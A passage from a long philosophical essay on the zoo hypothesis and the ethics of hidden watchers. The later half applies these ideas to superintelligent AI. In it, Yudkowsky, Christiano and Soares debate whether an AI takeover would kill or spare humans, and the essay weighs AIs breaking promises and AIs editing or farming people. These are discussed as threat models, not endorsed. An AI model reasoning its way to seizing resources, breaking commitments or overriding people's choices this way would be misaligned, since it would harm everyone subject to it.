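Many radio astronomers believed that aliens were trying to talk to us. Ball thought this greatly underestimated them. A much older civilisation would know that Earth was here and could easily announce itself, so he concluded that its silence must be deliberate. Felton (2023), in an article also titled *The Zoo Hypothesis*, quotes Ball's admission that the idea is "psychologically unpleasant". Ball also accepted that observations could refute the hypothesis but never confirm it, because the aliens would be able to avoid detection.

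### From indifference to the Petri dish

In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Ball (1985) later included the idea in a list of ten possible answers to Fermi's question. The first is that there is nobody else. The next few are that other civilisations are too primitive to know about us, are at our own level, or want to talk but can't attract our attention. Then comes the possibility that they know about us and don't care, because we pose no threat and have nothing they want. Ball considers this likely but very unpopular, since it "seems to downgrade mankind's importance".

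The zoo hypothesis covers the two answers in which aliens study us, slightly or in detail, without our noticing. Ball also lists aliens who occasionally dabble in our affairs, and aliens for whom we are a laboratory experiment, which he calls the "Petri-dish Hypothesis". He had raised the laboratory idea in 1973 and found it morbid and grotesque. His last answer is an all-powerful god.

Ball argues that science cannot deal with aliens who are dabblers, experimenters or gods, because we could not trust the results of our own experiments if aliens were interfering with us. A physicist who measured the speed of light might get whatever value the aliens wanted her to find.

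### Why watchers might stay silent

In a passage that Ball quotes, Kuiper and Morris suggested that a superior civilisation might stay silent because making all its knowledge available to us "would abort [our] further development". Ball agreed, because human researchers would have nothing left to discover. "Being a perpetual pupil is not to my liking," he wrote, adding that he would rather find out something that nobody else knew.

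He was less worried that contact would destroy human culture. He thought that cultures must be fairly similar to exchange ideas at all, and that the galaxy might have no civilisation similar enough to ours to do that damage.

Other writers have imagined watchers who are waiting for us to improve. Brin's *Xenology* mentions a quarantine that lasts until humanity reaches social maturity, and a rule of non-interference like *Star Trek*'s Prime Directive. The watchers might also have less noble motives. *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) points out that the word "zoo" suggests a public that comes to watch us for amusement.

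### One message would end the silence

The main objection to the zoo hypothesis is that every civilisation has to leave Earth alone. Suppose the galaxy has 1,000 civilisations, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of doing so. The chance that they all do is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With 10,000 civilisations, it falls to about one in 22,000. For a 95% chance that all 1,000 leave Earth alone, each would need about a 99.995% chance of doing so.

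The more common civilisations are, the harder it is to maintain the silence. This is a difficulty for the zoo hypothesis, which is meant to explain how civilisations could be common and still invisible.

The calculation assumes that each civilisation decides independently, which defenders of the hypothesis deny. Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, proposes that later civilisations might follow the lead of the first. His simulations suggest that the first could have been alone in the galaxy for up to 300 million years, according to Forgan's (2011) account of the work. It could have established a rule against interference before any other civilisation emerged.

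Forgan's own paper, *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, tests whether each civilisation could pass the rule on to the next. Nothing travels faster than light, so a new civilisation can adopt the rule from the start only if a signal reaches it in time. Forgan calculates H = c²T² − D², where c is the speed of light, T is the time between the two civilisations' arrivals and D is the distance between them. If H is negative, the signal arrives too late. For example, if two civilisations 30,000 light years apart arise 10,000 years apart, the first one's signal cannot reach the second until 20,000 years after the second arises, so the second will develop its own ideas about contact.

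In Forgan's simple model, H kept switching between positive and negative. In a more detailed simulation of a galaxy where complex life is rare, the chain broke at least once in all 30 runs. The first civilisation could still teach all the others itself if it survived long enough, but Forgan considers this unlikely.

Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, then asked how many separate groups would form. When civilisations lasted about 100,000 years, there were usually about three groups even in the most favourable case, and often hundreds. A single "Galactic Club" required many civilisations that lasted several million years on average and arose within a few million years of one another. This is a toy model, and groups that began separately could later agree on a policy. But Forgan thinks a galaxy-wide ban would most likely be one that some civilisations had imposed on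 others, so the civilisations that leave us alone might themselves be following rules set by others.

*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) suggests another reply, which is that artificial intelligences across the galaxy might join into one network. They would then need no agreement to stay silent, because there would be no rogue to break it. They might not even be hiding, since they could have better uses for their resources than talking to us. But a single network would also have no rival to restrain it if it changed its mind about Earth.

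The science fiction writer James Cambias (2024), in a blog post with the same title as Ball's paper, doubts that zookeepers could hide. Suppose their home is 500 light years away and they guard everything within 50 light years of Earth. To reach the far side of that region, their ships must travel 550 light years. Light from their home travels only 500 light years to reach us, so by the time the guards are in place, we should be able to see a star system launching starships. The argument holds only if such a system can't conceal its heat and radio signals, and Crawford assumes that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could.

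### "The zoo hypothesis or nothing"

Despite these objections, Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024) conclude in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo...* that technological civilisations are either extremely rare or deliberately hiding, as the zoo hypothesis proposes. They think humanity may be able to tell which within half a century.

By 2026 Crawford was leaning towards the view that such civilisations are rare, because he saw no reason why many of them would all obey the same rules. He also suggested looking for evidence of them in lunar soil. Any civilisation that works in space produces debris, and starlight would push the smallest specks into interstellar space. Watchers who hid everything else might be unable to stop this dust from drifting into the Solar System. Tiny grains of strange alloys in lunar soil could therefore show that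 other civilisations had existed, but not whether anyone was watching us.

Other recent work finds the choice too narrow. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) treats a celestial zoo as one of the more extreme explanations and argues for looking at mundane ones first. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) uses a model with eight uncertain quantities and finds many combinations of values for which the chance of contact is 5% or less. In many of them, life takes more than a billion years to emerge and become intelligent, or advanced civilisations don't last long. We should then expect no contact, even if nobody is hiding. The zoo hypothesis is probably false, but it is still useful for thinking about a protector that has kept its distance throughout history.

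### Would past achievements still count?

Ball, Forgan and Crawford try to explain why nobody has found aliens, but they say little about how being watched would affect human standing. Ball deliberately stops short of what he calls "the mists and vapors of philosophy and religion".

If the watchers announced that they had seen everything since before the pyramids and had never interfered, human achievements would lose very little of their value. Doctors and health workers would still have ended smallpox without their help. Secret help would diminish these achievements more, for the reasons given earlier about a protector that quietly repairs dams.

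Part of the pride in a discovery comes from being first. If the watching aliens had made the same discoveries earlier, humanity would lose its claim to priority, but its discoveries would still be its own work. The young Hungarian mathematician János Bolyai was in a similar position in 1832, when he learned that Carl Friedrich Gauss had privately reached much the same new geometry decades before. Bolyai was bitterly disappointed, but he had still worked it out for himself.

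This also exposes a weakness in Ball's reason for welcoming silence. If the watchers exist, they probably already know anything he could discover, and their silence only keeps him from finding out that they knew it first. Silence can still protect the chance to work things out without being told.

People could protect that chance themselves by refusing to look at the answers, as someone doing a crossword can ignore the solutions page. But among eight billion people, some would defect too. Somebody with a sick child, for example, would justifiably ask about the cure.

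Watching people can also wrong them without changing anything they do. If a landlord secretly films a tenant for years, she may never act differently because of it, but she can still legitimately complain when she finds the camera, because she had no say in who saw her. How far this applies to aliens depends on what they watch. In *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis*, de Magalhães (2015) supposes that they would pick up our radio and television broadcasts, which nobody was trying to keep private, so this would be much less serious than filming people in their bedrooms.

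### Respecting people or deciding for them

Cambias thinks that hidden watchers would be treating us with contempt. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) quotes his argument that a visitor who introduces himself and offers to leave if asked deals with us as equals, while one who sneaks around has "the attitude of a scientist watching bacteria". A reader of the site replied that even friendly contact can do harm, and that hidden watching might be the least bad choice.

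Kuiper and Morris's reason only partly supports the reader, because it concerns complete contact, in which the aliens share everything they know. The aliens could instead tell us that they exist and then answer only the questions we asked, which would leave us in control of most of our development. But they could not ask whether we wanted to know about them without revealing that they exist, and we could not then unlearn it. Outsiders face the same difficulty with the Sentinelese.

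De Magalhães proposes using ordinary radio and television to broadcast an invitation saying that humanity wants contact and may need help to survive. He thinks this would be safe because anyone in a position to receive it as intended would already know about us. Watchers who heard the invitation and stayed silent would have a weaker excuse, since they could no longer say that nobody on Earth had asked.

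The aliens could still reasonably doubt who was asking. De Magalhães would have a group of interested people, probably mostly scientists, draft the message and approve it after public consultation. Crawford points out that no institution has the authority to make such decisions for all humanity. Even if the aliens sincerely sought our consent, there might therefore be nobody able to give it.

If the watchers were waiting for us to reach some standard, they would be deciding for us in a stronger sense. Nobody on Earth would know the standard or be able to appeal against the result. Nielsen (2015), in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, imagines aliens surveying us and classifying us as a "late-adopter spacefaring civilization", because we could have expanded into space but preferred to spend our money on luxuries and prestige. If a voter thought the money was better spent on hospitals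 than on rockets, the aliens would count this against her.

Staying silent also lets people come to harm. Watchers who had been here for a thousand years would have seen the Black Death and done nothing. A child who died of plague in 1348 learned nothing from it, so it is misleading to speak of "our development" as if humanity were one student learning from hardship. Jamieson's objection to sacrificing individuals for their species would apply to these watchers too.

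The residents of an enclave would be in a better position because they would know their protector existed. When the enclave was founded, they could decide what the protector should tell them and when it should answer a call for help. Later generations could ask to change these terms.

### Wilderness, zoo or laboratory

Ball wrote "wilderness area or zoo" as if the two were much the same, but people would live very differently in each. Wardens guard a wilderness's boundary and leave its inhabitants alone, whereas zookeepers manage the animals' lives. Experimenters go further and deliberately create difficulties for the animals to see what happens.

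Ball's zoo is really a wilderness with hidden observers. Humans make all their own rules and control their own births, so in most respects they govern themselves. But they have nobody to appeal to, and they don't know whether anyone would stop them from settling other stars. A laboratory would be far worse. If experimenters had released the plague to see how cities would cope, the doctors who fought it would still have been brave, but they would have suffered as part of someone else's experiment.

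Smith, in the personal blog post *Sadly Pawing the Enclosure Glass*, proposes a different test, which is whether the watchers would recognise us as people if we came to them. People keep a lion in a zoo because they are sure it could never ask in writing to be let out. But if someone from an isolated people walked into Times Square, there would be no enclosure to return them to, and others would have to deal with them as a person.

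Ball saw that being ignored would hurt human pride more than any of these. *Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021) criticizes the zoo hypothesis for putting humans at "center stage", since without us the aliens would have nobody to hide from. But importance to others is closer to rank than to the standing at stake in an enclave, since a village that no tourist has heard of can run its own affairs at least as well as a famous one.

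People living in a wilderness could not tell if the watchers had turned it into a laboratory. Cambias observes that only the zookeepers' "moral fiber and devotion to the cause" would keep the zoo in existence, and Pettit objects to the same dependence on goodwill under a kind master. On Pettit's theory, if the watchers exist, no human community has ever been entirely free. Even the citizens of ancient Athens, who may have been free in relation to one another, would have been in the watchers' power without knowing it.

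Pettit could accept this, though it makes the Athenians' freedom depend partly on what was happening around another star. It seems more natural to say that they governed themselves but were less safe than they knew. They argued, voted and lived with the results, including some disastrous ones, and nobody overruled them. If watchers had been there all along, Athens would still have been truly self-governing, though under a power its citizens could neither see nor resist.

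## Does it matter why humanity is spared?

If Ball's watchers exist, people on Earth cannot tell why they stay away, and the residents of an enclave might not know their protector's reasons either. Those reasons would affect how long the protector's restraint lasted. Some philosophers think they would also matter in themselves, even if they never changed what the protector did.

A protector could have several reasons at once, and each could fail in its own way:

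| Reason for sparing humans | What the protector wants | What could end its restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Slight kindness | Humans to get what they want, at little cost | A higher cost, or a strange idea of what humans want |
| Conservation | Humanity to continue as a species or way of life | A preference for an improved version |
| Curiosity | To learn from humans | Something more interesting |
| Historical interest | A record of where it came from | A good enough copy |
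| Bargain | What humans give it in return | A cheaper source |
| Promise | To keep its word | A decision that the promise no longer binds it |
| Caution | To avoid provoking some other power | Evidence that no such power exists |
| Respect | To treat humans as they are entitled to be treated | A change in its values |

### The price of a little sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the common assumption that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the universe has so much else to use. Earth receives about 0.0000000454% of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that share to leave a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky points out that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, won't send you $77.18, the same share of his $170 billion fortune,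 even though he could easily afford to.

Yudkowsky later explained that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and that almost everything depends on that condition. Even if Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things until his money ran out, he could make only about 2.2 billion purchases, far fewer than the number of possible things to buy. Conversely, a superintelligence that did want people to live would not need a large Solar System to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

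The comparison leaves out what is at stake. Someone who would refuse a stranger $77 might gladly pay it to save eight billion lives. Yudkowsky could agree, because such a person already cares about lives. His point is that even a small sacrifice requires a motive, though a very weak one might be enough.

### A trillionth of an AI's resources

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AIs pursue the goals people intend), thinks an AI could easily have a motive that weak. In a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year. People would pay more than that to treat fictional characters well or to respect gods they are fairly sure do not exist. If the gain from killing everyone is that small, Christiano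 argues, even a tiny preference about humans would outweigh it.

Kindness, for Christiano, means caring about what weaker creatures want, not just liking to have them around. People care a little about whether actual cows get what they want, and he thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on the preferences of weak creatures. Humans are the only example so far of highly intelligent minds, so anyone confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth must be confident that it would be a million times less kind than humans are. Christiano also expects AIs to have many jumbled preferences, as people do, which makes kindness more likely to be among them.

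He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, largely because AIs fighting one another might seize resources in a hurry. An AI willing to devote only a trillionth of its resources to kindness would not spare people if that meant losing a war.

Soares replied that most ways of caring about humans would miss what humans want. He accepted that a trillionth might be enough if the AI spent it on people's preferences in exactly the right way. But it might simply grant wishes, and only the most careful people would end up alive and well. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. Soares doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. If we met a young alien species, he expected we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted.

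Yudkowsky and Soares extend this list in the online supplement to their book, offering illustrations rather than predictions. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that an AI with a slight wish for people to get what they want might govern them forever by the values of the 2020s, or satisfy their wishes for revenge as well as love. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous kind. Or it might copy everyone's brain into a computer and leave them alone there, and the first person to master the system would become a permanent dictator.

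Christiano answered that ordinary kind people ask the creatures they are trying to help what they want, and try something else if the creatures hate the help. He added that respecting someone's preferences usually includes letting them run their own lives. Soares replied that people might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Another commenter asked why a helper who was afraid of ruining the aliens' lives wouldn't just leave them alone.

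An enclave is roughly what that commenter had in mind. Most of the bad outcomes on these lists come from an AI doing things for people, so a promise of non-interference would rule them out, but it would not prevent the dictator in the computer. Christiano seems right that an AI that wanted people to get what they wanted could avoid the worst mistakes by consulting them. Soares's argument is stronger against an AI that wanted something only close to this, since it might not care what people answered. The exchange moved Soares a little towards thinking that an unfriendly AI might keep people and warp them rather than kill them.

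Even a slightly kind AI would have a reason to worry about humans, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another. Soares gives this as a reason for an AI to kill everyone. A commenter replied that stationing several superintelligent police officers beside each human would still take far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI could therefore spare people while watching every one of them, as a stricter version of Tegmark's gatekeeper would.

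### What a conservationist might edit

People are selective about which species they conserve. In *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people campaign for pandas while the giant earwig dies out with little notice. They also discuss screwworm flies, whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. With perfect technology, even people who loved nature might change these flies, for example so that the larvae release an anaesthetic or the adults lay their eggs in plants. An AI might find some human states of mind just as horrible, and breed new humans who "have music or loneliness edited out of them".

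Donaldson and Kymlicka would leave the fish on a reef alone, so a wish to preserve something need not come with a wish to improve it. But it can, which makes it a risky motive for an enclave to depend on. A conservationist could remove the residents' loneliness without asking them. Many might be glad to lose it, but their grandchildren would not know that anything was missing.

Curious watchers might leave people alone, as Kuiper and Morris supposed, because contact would cut short the development they wanted to see. But *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues that an AI looking for fascinating minds could probably build better ones out of the same matter. An AI that valued humans as relics might preserve their brains "in amber" or keep a digital record of their atoms. It might also sell the record to distant aliens, who could run copies of people in their own zoo.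 An AI could satisfy its historical interest without keeping people alive, so that interest seems a poor reason to expect a living enclave.

### Profit, honour and fear

A protector might also spare humans for its own benefit. Thompson (2025) uses a simple economic model to argue that even a greedy superintelligence would often not take everything. If humans could flee to a rival, competition would restrain it. If they had nowhere to go, it would have an "encompassing interest" in what they produced, as a ruler who lives on taxes benefits when the country prospers. If it had no long-term stake in them, they could still withhold future output, so it would do better to trade on credit than to steal.

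All three reasons require humans to produce something the superintelligence wants. The second is also a reason to farm people rather than leave them alone. Yudkowsky adds that economists' usual argument for trade does not rule out conquest. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but the stronger one may gain more by taking the other's land, as Europeans did in the Americas.

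Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would think it should keep a promise once doing so no longer served its interests. In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, they argue that honour began as a rough way for humans to protect their reputations among people they would deal with again, and that an AI trained differently would probably not develop it. They also think that a young AI could make a promise sincerely and still fail to bind the superintelligence it became, much as few adults feel bound by what they promised at the age of four.

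But adults do sometimes feel bound by promises they never made. Gorsuch held the United States to assurances that politicians had given the Creek more than 160 years earlier. A superintelligence could likewise adopt its younger self's promise as its own. That would depend on its values, which people might be unable to check when they accepted the promise.

Caution is a stranger motive for sparing humanity. A superintelligence might worry that it will one day meet a stronger power that judges newcomers by how they treat the weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) describes the uneasy watchfulness that a woodworker feels towards a power tool or a new sailor towards the sea, a kind of respect that the philosopher Joel Feinberg called *Respekt*. The superintelligence would have this attitude towards the stronger power, and humans would be safe only because that power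 might care about them.

### Doing the right thing for the wrong reason

Suppose two protectors treat people identically, one out of respect and the other for amusement. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, held in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* that motives are good or bad "only on account of their effects". On his view, residents should care about a protector's motive only because it helps them predict how they will be treated.

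Someone can reject utilitarianism and still think that motives don't affect whether an act is right. In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only to get good publicity. The tyrant has done what morality requires, but not for the reasons that make it required. Gibbard notes that the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross, who was not a utilitarian, argued in 1930 that motives never affect whether an act is right, though Ross thought they could make doing it morally good or bad.

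T. M. Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, similarly distinguishes an act's permissibility from its meaning. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, explains that an act's meaning is the significance, for the agent and for others, of the agent's willingness to do it for a particular reason. For example, a Mafioso who normally never pays for his meals pays one evening because he feels like showing off. He acts permissibly, since he owes the money, but he shows the restaurant's owner no respect. Likewise, a protector that left humans alone for amusement would be doing what it ought to do, but its restraint would mean something different from a respectful protector's.

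Scanlon allows that motives sometimes affect permissibility too. One reason, which Bentham would also give, is that motives help predict what the agent will do next. Another is that people may rely on them. A rich woman might be generous to a relative only because she thinks he cares about her health, when he cares only about her will. He wrongs her by taking advantage of her mistake. Similarly, suppose humans gave up their last weapons because they believed their protector respected them, and the protector knew they were mistaken. It would have wronged them even if it kept every rule it had agreed to.

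Lillehammer thinks motives can matter more directly. He imagines someone who tells your friends an embarrassing truth about you purely to humiliate you, and an official who demands your papers only because he enjoys his power. In both cases, the motive seems to be part of what makes the act wrong. A protector could likewise keep an enclave as a trophy to show how completely it had won. This objection is persuasive if the protector lets the residents or anyone else see what it is doing, but if it enjoys its victory in private, it is harder to say what it has done to them.

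### Kant and two kinds of respect

Immanuel Kant, who put respect for persons at the centre of ethics, thought that paternal government is despotic even when the ruler is benevolent. In his 1793 essay *On the Relationship of Theory to Practice in Political Right*, he describes a government that treats its people as a father treats young children. It decides how they ought to be happy, and they depend on its kindness to be happy at all. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism".

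His complaint is mainly about who decides how people live. It counts against Tegmark's benevolent dictator, whose theory of human flourishing shapes everyone's life, but much less against a protector that lets people seek happiness in their own way. The residents of an enclave would still depend on their protector's goodwill, but that would be true even if it acted from respect. The passage therefore shows that kindness does not excuse paternal rule, but it does not show that a bad motive spoils good treatment.

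Kant's distinction between dignity and price is more useful here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that something with a price is valuable because it is useful to someone, while a person's dignity is a worth that nothing else can replace. A protector that would exchange its million residents for a more entertaining million treats them as having a price, even if it never gets the chance.

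Stephen Darwall distinguishes two kinds of respect. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact about a person, such as their being a person, when deciding how to act. Appraisal respect means thinking well of someone's character. A judge who despises a defendant can still give him a fair hearing, which is recognition respect without appraisal respect. The reverse is also possible, since a swindler may admire the honesty of the man he is cheating.

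An AI that spared humans because it admired their courage would have appraisal respect for them, which they could lose by becoming cowards. If it spared them because they were persons, it would have recognition respect for them, which they would not have to keep earning. An AI that valued humans as a collector values rare stamps might have neither kind of respect, since it could prize their rarity without admiring them or caring that they were persons.

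### A collector and a party to a promise

Suppose two enclaves of a million people have the same written rules. In each, the residents govern themselves and may leave, but they may not build a rival superintelligence, and the protector stays outside. For the first century, nobody could tell the enclaves apart, but their protectors have different motives. One likes to own an example of every kind of civilisation. The other promised the founders that it would leave them and their descendants alone, and it values keeping its word.

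Then the humans become dull. They stop writing new music and mostly play cards. Suppose each enclave requires 1 unit of upkeep a year, and the collector at first gets 3 units of enjoyment from its enclave. If its enjoyment falls by 1% a year, it will drop below the upkeep after about 109 years, because 3 × 0.99^109 is roughly 1. The collector would then have a reason to close the enclave, replace the residents, or start a famine to make the enclave more interesting. The other protector may be equally bored, but its commitment to leave people alone never depended on finding them interesting.

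Suppose that many residents alter their brains and bodies so that they think faster and live for 500 years. A collector that wanted original humans would have a reason to stop them, or to change them back secretly. A collector that liked novelty might welcome the change. A protector bound by a promise would have no stake in the change, but it would have to decide whether the promise still applied. The word "descendants" would probably cover these people. If the founders had written "humans" instead, a literal-minded protector might conclude that the promise had lapsed, and the residents would then be safer with the collector that liked novelty. Marshall read the Cherokee treaty as the Cherokee would have understood it, and the residents would need their protector to read its promise just as generously.

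Finally, the residents ask their protector for new terms, under which it would send doctors during epidemics and give them twice as much sea to fish in. The collector would grant either request if it improved the collection, while the protector that made a promise would not have to grant either, because it promised only to stay away. But Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, points out that someone who is owed a duty can choose whether to insist on it or release the other person from it. The residents could therefore waive part of the promise to let doctors in, though a majority would need some authority to do this for everyone else. The collector's residents could also invite doctors in, but the collector does not believe it owes them its absence, so it would not think they had anything to waive.

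Most of these differences concern what each protector is likely to do. The difference in respect shows in how each would decide. The collector might treat a petition as more interesting behaviour, while the other protector would have to consider what it owed the petitioners.

### A collector that never loses interest

To separate respect completely from predictions about future treatment, suppose the collector's tastes are fixed. It will always like humans, however dull or altered they become, and it will grant exactly the requests the other protector would. Residents could then never notice a difference between the two enclaves. Bentham would say neither was better.

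Feinberg gives a reason to disagree. He imagines Nowheresville, a place with more kindness than the real world but no rights. People there are grateful when others treat them well, but they never think to complain when others don't, because they have no concept of being owed anything. Feinberg thinks they lack the practice of making claims on one another, and suggests that human dignity may simply be "the recognizable capacity to assert claims". The collector's residents could make claims on one another, but the collector would treat any claim on itself as a request. The residents of the other enclave could say "you promised", and their protector would accept that as a reason. They could not enforce the promise, but Feinberg notes that a claim can be valid even when the legal machinery for enforcing it has broken down.

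But the collector's residents have valid claims too. If killing or enslaving people is wrong, it is wrong whether or not the collector thinks so. The residents' standing as persons does not depend on the collector or its motive. They lack only a protector that acknowledges that standing. The inhabitants of Nowheresville are worse off in this respect, because they do not acknowledge their own standing.

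A protector can also spare humans only because it promised someone else that it would. Feinberg describes a boy who kicks his brother and is willing to apologise to their father but not to the brother. If the AIs in Tegmark's machine zones respected human property only because they had promised one another to do so, an AI that seized a farm would likewise apologise to the other AIs, and none of them would think it owed the farmer an apology.

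In 1945 the American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, removed Kyoto from the list of targets for the atomic bomb, largely because of its importance as an ancient capital. He also feared that destroying it would turn the Japanese towards the Soviet Union. The people of Kyoto had no less dignity for being spared for these reasons, and few of them would have chosen to die instead. But the planners then added Nagasaki to the list. Its people had as strong a claim to live as the people of Kyoto, and anyone acting on that claim would have had the same reason to spare both cities.

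People also care more about motives in close relationships. Most people care a great deal whether their spouse married them for love or money, but very little why a stranger on a bus decides not to rob them. A protector that stayed away would be more like the stranger. If it became the residents' doctor, teacher and adviser, they would have much more reason to mind that it saw them as part of a collection.
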